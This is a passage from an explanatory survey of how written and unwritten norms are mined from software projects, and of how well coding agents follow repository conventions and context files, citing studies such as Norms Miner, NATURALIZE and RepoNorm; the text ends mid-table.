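Social scientists have their own method for analysing rules like these. The *institutional grammar*, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995, divides a statement into up to five components. For Python's rule about security problems, they would be:

- **Attributes** (whom the statement covers): unstated, but presumably everyone in the project
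- **Deontic** (whether they may, must or must not act): should not
- **Aim** (the action): discuss security problems and fixes in public channels
- **Conditions** (when or where it applies): until an official channel announces a fix
- **Or else** (the penalty): unstated

Filling in the first component takes some judgement, because "everyone" could mean only the project's developers or also outside researchers who discover a flaw. The narrower reading leaves an agent working for an outside researcher free to publish, while under the broader one the rule is meant to bind people who never joined the project.

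Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five components a *rule*, one without a penalty a *norm*, and one with neither a penalty nor a deontic a *shared strategy*, such as "contributors explain their changes". Their sense of "norm" is therefore narrower than the one used for contracts. Unlike Gao and Singh's model, their grammar in its original form has no component for the party to whom a duty is owed.

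*Open Source Software Sustainability* (2022) applied institutional analysis to the Apache Software Foundation's Incubator, which prepares new projects to join the foundation. The study found that deep-learning models could identify institutional statements in the projects' text. It modeled which projects would last by combining these statements with data on how developers collaborated. There is a lot of such text to study, since a survey cited by Chakraborti et al. (2024) counted 101 active non-profit foundations hosting more than 1,600 open-source projects in 2018.

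Mistakes about individual statements are acceptable in research on whether projects survive if the overall pattern is right, but not for an agent, which has to act on each statement separately. Even after a sentence is identified as institutional, its components still have to be filled in, including the ones its author left out.

### Norms from bug reports

When people report that a program did something wrong, they imply a standard that it failed to meet, though they rarely set out to state one. *Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms* (Avery, Dam and colleagues, 2016) presents Norms Miner, a tool for extracting these standards.

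The researchers randomly selected 200 closed reports about Apache Ant, a tool for building Java programs, and 100 about the Eclipse Platform, which programmers use to write code. Removing spam and reports that contained only code or error messages left 178 reports for Ant and 94 for Eclipse. Two people from outside the project marked the sentences that contained norms, classified them, and chose the one in each report that best expressed its purpose. They discussed their differences until they agreed. The result was a gold standard of 162 norms for Ant and 64 for Eclipse.

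Norms Miner assumes that each bug report contains at most one norm, because projects commonly ask for one bug per report. It cleans the text, picks the most promising sentence, identifies features such as tense and negation, classifies the norm, and then extracts its parts. The four classes are existing obligations, existing prohibitions, obligations requested for the future, and prohibitions requested for the future. Avery and colleagues left out permissions because bug reports rarely discuss them.

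In report 39934, an Ant user complained about filters files, which list text for Ant to replace as it copies other files. The user wrote that after a change to a filters file, "ant should regenerate new copies". This is how the complaint became a norm:

1. The sentence resembled the report's title, came early and contained "should", all of which raised its score. It lost points for being short and for starting with "if", but it still beat every other sentence in the report.
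2. Norms Miner noted the present tense, a word for modification and a word for a strong expectation.
3. A classifier used these features to label the sentence as the violation of an existing obligation.
4. A parser found the subject ("ant"), the predicate ("should regenerate"), the object ("new copies") and the antecedent (the change to the filters file).

The result amounts to this rule:

```
If a filters file changes, Ant must regenerate the copies.
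```

Some conversions are less direct. In report 38458, a user complained that some of Ant's code "can throw NullPointerExceptions", a type of error that can crash a program. Norms Miner extracted those words and labelled them as a violation of a prohibition. An agent that read the words without the label might take them as permission to cause the error.

An agent can still derive the wrong rule from a labelled sentence. In another report, a user couldn't compile a web page with Ant, and the gist of the extracted sentence is "I cannot compile". Norms Miner labelled this as a violated obligation, the same label it gave the filters-file sentence. The filters-file sentence describes what Ant should do, but this one describes what Ant failed to do, so an agent has to reverse it to get the right rule. Nothing in the output shows which of the two sentences to reverse.

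Each of these examples also rests on one person's expectation. Avery and colleagues used closed reports, but developers can close a report because they think the user is mistaken. The problem is worse for requests. One extracted "future obligation" is a user's remark that it would be nice to combine sets of files in a certain way, which obliges nobody unless the developers agree.

### How well did it work?

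Avery and colleagues report a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, but only for classifying norms in the Ant reports. The tool's final output is much less complete.

| Stage | Ant | Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right sentence (F-measure) | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Classifying the norm (F-measure) | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Extracting the norm (precision) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Extracting the norm (recall) | 0.15 | 0.14 |

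Across both projects, Norms Miner produced 43 norms, of which 34 were correct. The gold standard had 226 norms, so Norms Miner missed about 85% of them. An agent could learn a few useful expectations from the output, but it couldn't infer that a behaviour was acceptable just because no extracted norm forbade it.

The tool lost most of the norms at the last stage, because it produced a norm only when the parser found a subject, a predicate and an object. Avery and colleagues attribute this to the parser having been trained on newspaper articles, which are more grammatical than bug reports and contain less jargon. A current language model would probably recover many of the lost norms.

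The drop from Ant to Eclipse has a different cause. Avery and colleagues wrote the rules for choosing a sentence after studying Ant reports, and these rules found the right sentence in only 29 of the 64 Eclipse reports with norms. The classifier was right on 21 of those 29. People in the two projects evidently write bug reports differently, so a method that works on one project may need new rules for another.

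Almost all the extracted norms concerned the software rather than its contributors. For a coding agent, they are requirements for the program it is working on. Very few cover how the agent should behave in the project, such as whether it may submit a fix without review. Avery and colleagues report that they did find norms between people in a preliminary run on a mailing list.

### Learning conventions from code

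Some expectations are never written down. Allamanis and colleagues distinguish a project's *laws*, which are stated and enforced, from its *mores*, common practices that develop without planning. Their program, NATURALIZE, learns naming and formatting habits directly from code.

NATURALIZE is meant to catch unclear names in code before a reviewer has to. Its motivating example is a change that a Microsoft developer submitted in February 2014. The code worked, but a reviewer thought the names "res" and "str" didn't explain what the values were, so the developer changed them to "queryResults" and "queryStrings".

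It does this in two stages. First, it collects alternatives to a name from similar places elsewhere in the project. Then it uses a statistical language model, trained on the project's code, to score each version. A common model of this kind, called an *n-gram* model, estimates the probability of each word or symbol from the few that come before it. The probability of a whole piece of code x is

```
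P(x) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × ... × P(xm | the previous n − 1 items)
```

where x1 to xm are the words and symbols in order. Code that resembles the rest of the project gets a higher probability. The program compares logarithms of these probabilities and suggests a change only if the alternative is sufficiently better.

Suppose that renaming "res" to "queryResults" makes a piece of code 30 times as probable. The natural logarithm of its probability then rises by about 3.4. With a threshold of 2, the program would suggest the new name. If the code became only three times as probable, the logarithm would rise by about 1.1 and the program would suggest nothing.

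NATURALIZE treats rare names as a group and keeps a rare name if such names often occur in a similar context. A simpler version of this method would replace every unusual name with a common one, which would be a mistake when the code does something unusual.

Allamanis and colleagues report that the program's top naming suggestions were 94% accurate and that its formatting suggestions had a mean accuracy of at least 96%. They also used it to write 18 patches for five popular Java projects, whose developers accepted 14. The patches are the more interesting evidence for norm mining because the projects' own developers judged them. But accepting a new name shows only that the developers didn't mind the change, and they might have accepted the old name just as readily from a contributor.

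NATURALIZE can turn the habits it finds into settings for a code formatter, and another of its tools rejects changes that depart too far from them. A habit can become a requirement without anyone in the project proposing it. Allamanis and colleagues call the program descriptive and say that a person must approve its suggestions. The user also chooses whether it learns from the current project or from a collection of well-regarded projects, and a line of code that is conventional in one may be odd in the other.

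NATURALIZE makes no recommendation where a project has no consistent habit. In the Microsoft project, some empty methods had a space between their braces and others didn't, so a developer who asked which to use would learn that the project had no convention.

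## When does a pattern of behaviour show that a norm exists?

A pattern of behaviour is good evidence of a norm when people object to departures from it. How often people follow the pattern is weaker evidence, because each person may have a separate reason for acting the same way, and because people often break real norms. A program like NATURALIZE can find that a project's contributors nearly always name variables in the same way, but its analysis doesn't show whether anyone would object if a newcomer named them differently.

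### Habit, tooling or norm

Suppose nearly every change to a project comes with a long explanatory message. Contributors may write long messages out of habit, because they find them useful later. Their editor may insert a template that makes every message long. Or the project may expect an explanation, which is a norm. The log would look the same in all three cases, but an agent that submits a change with a one-word message will get into trouble only if the norm exists.

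Dam and colleagues count a convention as a norm only once the community starts to sanction violations. In a community with few written rules, an observer can therefore look for sanctions to identify norms. The definition fits contracts less well, because a clause can bind a company that nobody ever reprimands.

A norm can exist even when it is often broken. If 60 of 100 changes to a project lack an explanation and maintainers complain about 50 of those 60, the project probably has a norm that changes should be explained.

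### Ninety bug fixes with tests

Suppose contributors submit 100 bug fixes to a project, and 90 include a test, a short program that checks that the bug is gone. Reviewers ask for a test on eight of the other ten. Either the project has a norm requiring tests, or its developers only have a habit of writing them.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to weigh the two explanations:

```
odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | norm) / P(evidence | habit)
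```

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 favours the norm, and a ratio below 1 favours the habit.

Start with the frequency. If a norm would lead developers to include tests 90% of the time, and habit would too, the ratio is

```
(0.9^90 × 0.1^10) / (0.9^90 × 0.1^10) = 1
```

The 90 tests therefore do not change the odds that a norm exists, and another thousand fixes with the same rate of testing would not change them either. Frequency would help only if the observer knew that developers without a norm behave differently, for instance by writing tests for only half of their fixes.

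The reactions are much more informative. Suppose that a missing test draws a request with probability 0.8 if there is a norm and 0.1 if there isn't. Then:

```
eight requests:         (0.8 / 0.1)^8  = 16,777,216
two missing requests:   (0.2 / 0.9)^2  ≈ 0.0494
likelihood ratio:       16,777,216 × 0.0494 ≈ 830,000
```

So the reactions favour the norm by about 800,000 to 1. Even an observer who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a norm would end up nearly certain that one exists.

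Ten bug fixes don't justify that much certainty. One problem is that the guess of 0.1 may be too low. Many reviewers suggest tests just to be helpful, and if they did so 40% of the time without any norm, the ratio would fall to about 28.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the ten cases as independent. If one reviewer handled all ten fixes, her eight requests may express a single opinion. Suppose that in projects with no norm, 5% of reviewers still ask for tests as often as they would under a norm. Then the evidence is at least 5% as probable without a norm as with one, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however many tests this reviewer asks for.

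Requests from a second reviewer are much stronger evidence of a norm than further requests from the first. If two reviewers handled five fixes each and each asked for four tests, the same assumptions give a ratio of about 380. This ratio is valid only if the two formed their views separately, but they may have learned the practice at the same company, or one may be copying the other. If a bot posts the requests, all eight come from one person's decision to switch it on.

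An observer should therefore count the people who object and check whether they have the authority to reject work. If maintainers accept the fixes without tests anyway, the requests look more like advice. The observer should also check whether the two fixes that drew no request have something in common. If both only corrected spelling in an error message, the norm may have an exception for trivial fixes.

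### Bayesian norm identification

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, built a program that tracks the odds that each candidate norm exists, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms. They tested it on simulated agents travelling through a network of 35 points, where a norm might forbid agents to visit point b or require them to go from a directly to c.

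It uses odds because the candidate norms overlap, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1. For example, if an agent at a can go only to b or c, a ban on going to b has the same effect as a duty to go to c.

The program uses two kinds of evidence, and the first is sanctions. In the experiments, agents had a 99% chance of noticing a violation and a 99% chance of sanctioning one they noticed. There was also a 1% chance at each step that an agent would be punished for some other reason, such as malice or the punisher's personal values. The probability of seeing a punishment after a violation is therefore

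```
0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98
```

The probability of punishment without a violation is 0.01, so a single punishment multiplies the odds that a norm exists by about 98. An unpunished violation divides them by about 50. In the bug-fix example, a request multiplies the odds by only 8, and a missing request divides them by 4.5. Human reviewers are probably closer to the bug-fix figures, so a program needs more cases to learn a norm from their behaviour.

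The second kind of evidence is the route that an agent chooses. The calculation assumes that the agent's destination and the routes to it are known. Suppose there are two routes, and only one passes through b. With no norm, the agent would avoid b half the time. If b is banned and agents take the ban into account 99% of the time, the agent would avoid b on 99.5% of trips. Each trip that avoids b therefore roughly doubles the odds that there is a ban, while a trip through b divides them by 100.

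The frequency of a behaviour can be evidence of a norm if the observer knows what people would do without the norm. In the experiments, every route was equally attractive. If the road through b were slower, agents would avoid it to save time, and the program would wrongly infer that it was prohibited. Cranefield and colleagues propose giving unattractive routes less weight. A similar adjustment is harder for bug fixes, because nobody knows how many tests a project's developers would write without a norm.

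The table gives the results after 20 observations. *Precision* here is the share of the program's own plans that complied with the real norms, and *recall* is the share of compliant plans that the program still considered acceptable.

| How often agents disregarded the norms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.8% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 67.4% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 81.0% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 74.2% |

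The method still works when violations are common, which was its main purpose. Earlier methods were designed for agents that either broke norms regularly or obeyed them nearly always. After 20 observations, a method that used only sanctions had a recall of at most about 5%, and one that used only routes had a recall of zero. Both inferred so many false norms that they ruled out almost everything the agents could legitimately do. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour their program, because they wrote the test norms in its formal language.

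A precision of around 60% would still be poor for a working agent, since about four in ten of its plans would break a real norm. The program also multiplies its evidence as if every punishment were independent, so a bully who punished the same harmless act ten times would count as ten witnesses. Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to punishments from agents that often punish trustworthy ones, which would also limit the influence of a reviewer with unusual tastes.

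The simulation's designers chose the rates of punishment, but someone would have to estimate them for a real project. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) reported that there was little research on how norms are inferred, apart from a few simulations.

### Style violations in three Java projects

Dam and colleagues examined how well contributors to three real projects followed coding conventions. The projects were JEdit, a text editor; ArgoUML, a tool for drawing software diagrams; and Glassfish, which runs web applications. The team used Checkstyle to test the code against 15 conventions and found 16,172 violations in JEdit, 147,268 in Glassfish and 10,004 in ArgoUML. Four of the conventions show how uneven the results were:

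| Convention | In the official Java conventions? | JEdit | Glassfish | ArgoUML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lines to 80 characters | Yes | 9,178 | 84,960 | 2,121 |
| Restrict how other programmers can extend a class | No | 2,850 | 30,723 | 5,320 |
| Import classes by name, not whole packages at once | No | 716 | 4,252 | 4 |
| Don't import from banned packages | No | 0 | 38 | 0 |

Writing a convention down doesn't ensure that people follow it. The official Java conventions limit lines to 80 characters, and Dam and colleagues say these projects expected their developers to use those conventions. Yet all three projects contained thousands of longer lines.

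The violation counts don't measure how often contributors broke their own project's rules. Only three of the 15 conventions come from the official document. Dam and colleagues describe the other 12 as good practices that emerged informally, and these account for 43% of the violations in JEdit, 42% in Glassfish and 79% in ArgoUML. A project may never have adopted some of them. Checkstyle can enforce almost any coding standard, so its default settings may not match a project's own. If a project allowed lines of 100 characters, a test with an 80-character limit would report violations in code that the project's maintainers considered correct.

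The violation totals also can't be used to rank the projects. Glassfish had nearly 15 times as many violations as ArgoUML, but the paper doesn't give project sizes, so Glassfish may simply have had more code.

Dam and colleagues suggest that differences between conventions may reflect how strictly each community enforced them. The figures for imports fit this idea. ArgoUML had only four imports of whole packages, against 716 in JEdit, although the official conventions don't mention the practice. ArgoUML's maintainers may have objected to such imports, or its developers may have used an editor that wrote out the class names automatically. The code would look the same in either case.

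To compare conventions fairly, a researcher has to count the opportunities to break each one. Kupari, Giacaman and Terragni (2026) did this for 1,036 popular Java projects in *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices*. For example, they divided the number of badly named variables by the total number of variables, and the number of empty error handlers by the total number of error handlers. They counted a project as following a practice if it violated that practice in fewer than 5% of the relevant places.

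They also checked whether projects that claimed to follow a style guide did better:

| What the project's files mention | Projects | Share meeting the 5% threshold for programming practices |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Java Style Guide | 16 | 75% |
| Code style in general | 140 | 65% |
| No coding standard | 880 | 66% |

A written commitment made little difference, if any. Of the 16 projects that named Google's guide, 12 (75%) met the threshold, compared with 66% of the projects with no stated standard. If the true rate were 66% for both groups, 12 or more of the 16 would meet the threshold by chance about a third of the time. Mentioning code style in general made no visible difference. Kupari and colleagues infer that many projects follow good practices implicitly. That may be true, but developers can also avoid an empty error handler because it hides bugs, not because they are following a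 norm.

Kupari and colleagues' use of the word "violation" needs the same caution as the Checkstyle counts. Only 16 of the projects had adopted Google's guide, so a violation in the other 1,020 is a departure from a guide that their developers had never said they would follow. Kupari and colleagues also set their own minimum of ten words for documentation comments.

Low compliance with lists of coding practices is not new. Elish and Offutt (2002) checked 100 open-source Java classes against 16 standard practices and found that only 4% had no violations.

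### Do projects run the way they say they do?

A project's own contribution guide is a better standard than a general style guide because the project chose it. *Do as I Do, Not as I Say* (Elazhary, Storey and colleagues, 2019) studied 53 GitHub projects with written guidelines, using records of changes, reported issues and requests to merge code to reconstruct how people actually contributed. About 68% of the projects diverged significantly from their prescribed process.

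When practice diverges from a written rule, contributors can be breaking the rule or the rule can be out of date. Maintainers' reactions would help to tell these apart. If maintainers send back work that skipped a required step, the rule is still in force. If they accept such work year after year without comment, the project's members have probably abandoned the step and forgotten to edit the written rule.

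This distinction matters for tools that repair contribution guides. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) presents ContribAlign, which looks for gaps in a project's guide and uses evidence from the repository to supplement and revise it. This could save newcomers from following obsolete instructions. But a tool that relied on frequency alone could delete a norm because people often break it, or turn a habit into a requirement. In the bug-fix example, it would add "include a test" to the guide whether reviewers had asked for eight missing tests or none.

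In *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) compared written governance with practice in 208 projects in the Apache Software Foundation's Incubator. They split 234 of the foundation's policies into 422 rules and used language models to extract about two million descriptions of activities from developers' emails. About 493,000 of these concerned recurring activities on 42 topics that the policies also covered, such as voting, licensing and releases.

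The study first tested whether projects were most active on the topics with the most rules. The correlation was weak (0.23) and not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with only 42 topics, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Even a true correlation of zero wouldn't mean that projects ignored the rules, because the foundation mostly regulates administrative matters and leaves technical work, which takes up much of the developers' time, to the projects.

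Chakraborti and colleagues then measured how closely the emails resembled the policies. A language model compared each activity in the emails with every rule on the same topic and gave the activity the score of its closest match, from 0 to 1. Topics with more rules had higher average scores (correlation 0.744, p < 0.001). They conclude that developers respect the policies on topics that the foundation regulates extensively.

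The scoring method could produce part of this correlation even if the policies had no effect on behaviour, because an activity on a topic with many rules has more chances to match one closely. If the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of two would average 0.67 and the highest of twenty 0.95.

A message's similarity to a rule also doesn't show that anyone complied with it. One Apache policy requires a committee to notify the board after a vote and then wait 72 hours before inviting a new member. An email asking "Do we really have to wait 72 hours before inviting her?" closely resembles the rule, but its author may be about to break that rule. To find out whether the committee complied, a program would have to compare the date of the notice with the date of the invitation. Chakraborti and colleagues considered testing for direct compliance but decided that a yes-or-no measure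 would miss gradual change and fit informal conversation badly.

The emails also contain norms that the foundation never wrote. Its Incubator policies have no rule on whether someone must review a change before it enters the code. In 2017, developers of the NetBeans project discussed requiring prior review on a branch being prepared for release and allowing later review on other branches. An agent that had read only the foundation's policies wouldn't know that the need for prior review might depend on the branch.

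More discussion of a rule can be a sign that a project is struggling. Projects with more activity around reporting to the Incubator were less likely to graduate from it. Chakraborti and colleagues think this is because the foundation asks struggling projects to report more often. A program that measured a norm's strength by how often people mentioned it would rate the reporting norm strongest in the projects that had difficulty meeting it.

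### The evidence that is missing

The emails hardly mentioned 106 of the 422 Apache rules. Chakraborti and colleagues note that formal policies are often outdated and far from daily practice. But people also rarely discuss a rule that everyone obeys, or one for a situation that hasn't arisen, so a lack of discussion alone doesn't show that a rule is no longer followed.

Some of the relevant discussion is private. Apache has a saying, "If it didn't happen on the mailing list, it didn't happen", but its projects also have closed lists, mainly for personnel matters such as votes on new members and breaches of a code of conduct. The study could not include the closed lists. A program that reads only the public lists will therefore find many reactions to missed deadlines but few to harassment, and might conclude that the community cares more about deadlines.

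A norm can be hard to detect once the people who broke it have left or learned to follow it. Suppose that reviewers criticise twenty newcomers for submitting fixes without tests. Fifteen give up on the project, and the other five learn to write tests. A program that reads only the following year's records will find that every fix includes tests and that nobody complains about missing ones. It cannot tell from those records whether writing tests is a norm or just a habit.

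Reviewers can also enforce a norm silently, by trusting the offender less. In the bug-fix example, reviewers did not request tests for two fixes that lacked them, and the calculation counted both cases as evidence against a norm. If the reviewers ignored those fixes until the contributors went away, the silence was a sanction, and both cases should have counted as evidence for the norm.

Some projects use an automated checker, Checkstyle, to reject new code that breaks their rules. The accepted code then contains no violations for anyone to complain about, so a program that looks for reprimands will find the least evidence for the rules that the project enforces most strictly.

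JEdit and ArgoUML had no imports from banned packages, but the code alone can't show whether a check blocked them or nobody ever tried to add one. The check's settings are better evidence than the code in such cases, although someone may have copied them from another project without much thought. Logs of rejected submissions are better still, if the project keeps them.

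## Do coding agents follow the conventions a repository sets out?

Coding agents follow many of a project's conventions and break many others, even when their code works. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 tasks in established projects and found that they broke 43.1% of the project rules that applied. Agents follow more of the rules when the rules are available to them, but there is little evidence that this makes them better at the task itself.

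A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing a project's files and running commands. It can find the project's conventions in the code, in guides written for people, or in a file written for agents.

### Files written for agents

A *context file* contains a project's standing instructions for coding agents. It is usually named AGENTS.md, an open format, or CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's agent Claude Code reads. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding tools load the file automatically at the start of a session.

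A contribution guide written for people works only if the agent opens and reads it. Dang and colleagues gave agents the web address of each project's guides and told them to look there first. The agents tried to open a guide in 28.9% of runs and retrieved some of its text in only 12.6%.

A guide for people can also leave out more than a file for agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) points out that human contributors learn a project's norms through code review, while an agent often starts a task without that history. An agent can repeat a mistake in every session until someone adds the correction to its instruction file, whereas a person may need to be corrected only once.

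Zarzycki checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder, compared with 59.6% of the 89 most popular. When a repository had both files, CLAUDE.md usually only pointed to AGENTS.md.

Maintainers often use coding agents to help write these files. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each have an `/init` command that drafts a context file from the repository. About 16% of the projects' instructions still had wording or headings typical of such a draft. Most of these matched Claude Code's drafts, which are the easiest to recognise. Contributors had edited about four in five of all the sets of instructions after creating them, which suggests that maintainers revise the drafts too.

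### Norms, facts and advice in one file

Here is an invented context file for a small invoicing program:

```
1. Tax rules are in src/tax/, with one file per country.
2. Run the tests with "make test".
3. Run the tests before every commit.
4. Add an entry to CHANGES.md for any change that users will notice.
5. Never edit files in generated/. Edit the templates instead.
6. Prefer short functions.
7. You may fix spelling in comments without opening an issue.
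8. A maintainer can waive rule 4.
```

| Line | Kind | What an agent should take from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact | Where to look |
| 2 | Fact | Which command runs the tests |
| 3, 4 | Obligation | What it must do, and when |
| 5 | Prohibition | What it must not do, and what to do instead |
| 6 | Advice | What to do if nothing important speaks against it |
| 7 | Permission | What it may do without asking |
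| 8 | Power | Who can lift an obligation |

Line 2 is an imperative, but it only describes how to run the tests, which is another example of von Wright's point about grammar. An agent that read it as an obligation might run the whole test suite after fixing a typo. Line 3 creates the duty and depends on line 2 for the command.

### What large samples contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025) studied 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories and sorted their contents into 16 types of instruction. The most common were test procedures (in 75.9% of files), implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%). The files contained few safeguards for security or performance, tended to be hard to read, and grew through frequent small additions.

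A smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025), examined 253 CLAUDE.md files from 242 repositories. Most of the files had one main heading and several subsections, and contained mainly commands, technical notes and descriptions of the architecture.

These categories don't separate norms from facts, because a section on testing may contain both lines 2 and 3 of the invented file. Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify each one. In the average project, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references such as commands and pointers to other files. A program that treated every statement as a norm would misclassify nearly half of them.

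The study's split between rules and descriptions is more reliable than its figures for subject area. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements himself before seeing the models' answers. He and the models agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases, but on its subject area in only 43–50%.

Nearly three-quarters of the instructions came with no reason, which makes unusual cases harder for an agent to handle. If line 5 included a note that a build script overwrites everything in generated/, the agent could work out that a file the script never touches is probably safe to edit.

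Voria and colleagues asked how many instructions can be checked. They extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of context files written for Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. To count as checkable, an instruction had to be explicit, describe something an agent could do, and leave evidence in the files or other records of a change. A language model judged that 44% met all three conditions, but in a sample that a person reviewed, the figure was 28%. Line 3 fails the last condition because the code looks the same whether or not the agent ran the tests first.

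### Do context files help agents finish their tasks?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on the same tasks with and without context files. Of these tasks, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems reported in 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had context files, so the team tested only generated ones on these tasks. The team also built a benchmark of 138 bug fixes and feature requests from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written context files. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

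These are the success rates on the new benchmark:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither developer-written nor generated files made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, but developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038). The paper gives this advantage as 7%, which must be a relative figure, since the gap in the table is about four percentage points.

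The files also made the agents more expensive to run. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. With Sonnet 4.5, a task on the new benchmark cost $1.15 without a file, $1.33 with a generated file and $1.30 with the developers' file.

The extra cost came partly from agents following the instructions in context files. Agents with a context file ran more tests, searched more files and used more of the project's own tools. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap may exist because projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. But agents also used project-specific tools more with a context file than without one on the same tasks.

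Other studies agree about success but not about running time and token use. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit to correctness in three Python repositories, although the study was too small to rule out gains of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite. Voria and colleagues cite research by Lulla and colleagues in which an AGENTS.md file was associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. A file might save time by naming the right test command, but any extra checks it required would take more time.

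Gloaguen and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, on a programming language that models know well. Their results are also weak evidence about whether the files are worth having, since a maintainer may write "add a changelog entry" because users need the entry, not because it will help the agent fix the bug.

### Can an agent use mined conventions?

Generating a context file tests norm mining, because a program has to work out from the repository what an agent needs to know. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that their generated files mostly repeated existing documentation. When they removed the documentation from the repositories, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. So the generated files contained useful information, but agents could normally find it in the documentation.

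*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a program that generates norms instead of general guidance. It extracts written rules and implicit conventions, checks them against the repository, and puts the ones it accepts in files that agents can consult. Each entry includes the norm's scope, conditions, exceptions and evidence.

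The team tested three models on 121 tasks from six Python repositories. It scored whether the models followed *contribution rules*, such as those on tests, documentation, changelogs and style, separately from whether the code worked.

| Model | Contribution rules followed, without RepoNorm | With RepoNorm | Tasks solved, without RepoNorm | With RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 49.2% | 59.5% | 68.6% |
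| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 33.3% | 30.6% | 36.4% |

The improvement in rule-following was statistically significant for all three models, but the improvement in tasks solved was not. With general documentation generated by another program, CodeWiki, compliance with contribution rules remained between 25.6% and 34.8%. This suggests that agents benefited from having the norms picked out for them, not just from having more to read.

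Working code can still break a convention. Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, requires a changelog entry with each code change. In one failure, Qwen, working without RepoNorm, added a feature to Jinja, wrote tests and updated the documentation. Its code passed all 171 functional checks, but it didn't add the entry. The rule was in the contribution guide in Jinja's repository, but the task description didn't mention it.

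The second convention was implicit. Tiktoken, which splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before processing them, and a comment in the code explains why. No written rule required new code paths to make the same repair, so an agent had to infer the norm from the existing code. DeepSeek added a path that skipped the repair, and its code passed all 18 checks because none of them tested that path with such characters.

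RepoNorm still missed most of what the agents needed. In a sample of 300 accepted entries, 86% were correct in every field, but the entries fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms on the researchers' list. When an automated reviewer accepted more candidates, full coverage rose to 84 norms and precision fell to 75%. He and colleagues didn't test whether agents do better with the larger, less accurate set.

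Even with RepoNorm, few submissions passed all the functional tests and every applicable norm check. DeepSeek did so on ten of the 121 tasks, compared with four without RepoNorm. The experiment didn't compare RepoNorm with context files written by developers, so it can't show whether mined norms are better or worse than those a maintainer writes.

### Compliance in real projects

Voria and colleagues checked for compliance in coding agents' past work. They collected 6,541 commits (recorded changes) by agents in 268 repositories and matched each commit to the context file in force at the time. A language model then wrote a separate script to check each instruction. For a naming rule, for example, the script searched the changed files for names in the wrong style.

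Of the 2,053 instructions that could be tested, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. This split is partly because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could score only 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% still scored 0% or 100%.

Faulty scripts probably explain some of the instructions that agents appeared never to follow. When a reviewer checked 94 of the scripts, only 71% tested what they were supposed to. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. Suppose a context file says to name test files after the feature, "such as test_login.py". A script that looks for test_login.py will fail every commit about any other feature, even if the agent named its files correctly.

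The figure for instructions that agents always followed doesn't measure how much the files changed agents' behavior either. An agent told to use a project's naming style might have copied it from the surrounding code anyway. To find out, researchers would have to run the same tasks without the instruction.

Copilot's commits followed 66% of their instructions on average, and Claude Code's followed 52%. These rates aren't a fair way to rank the agents because they worked in different repositories under different instructions.

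### Working code that breaks the rules

Dang and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-CC, gives every agent the same tasks and rules. It contains 823 mandatory rules, each with a program to check it, from the documentation of 12 Python projects. Agents had to fix a reported problem and prepare a complete submission, including commit messages and a *pull request*, which asks maintainers to merge the change.

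Four models each worked in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In one setting the agents had to find the rules through the projects' web pages, and in the other they had all the rules in a local file. These are the average compliance rates in OpenHands:

| Type of rule | Agents had to find the rules | Agents had the rules in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
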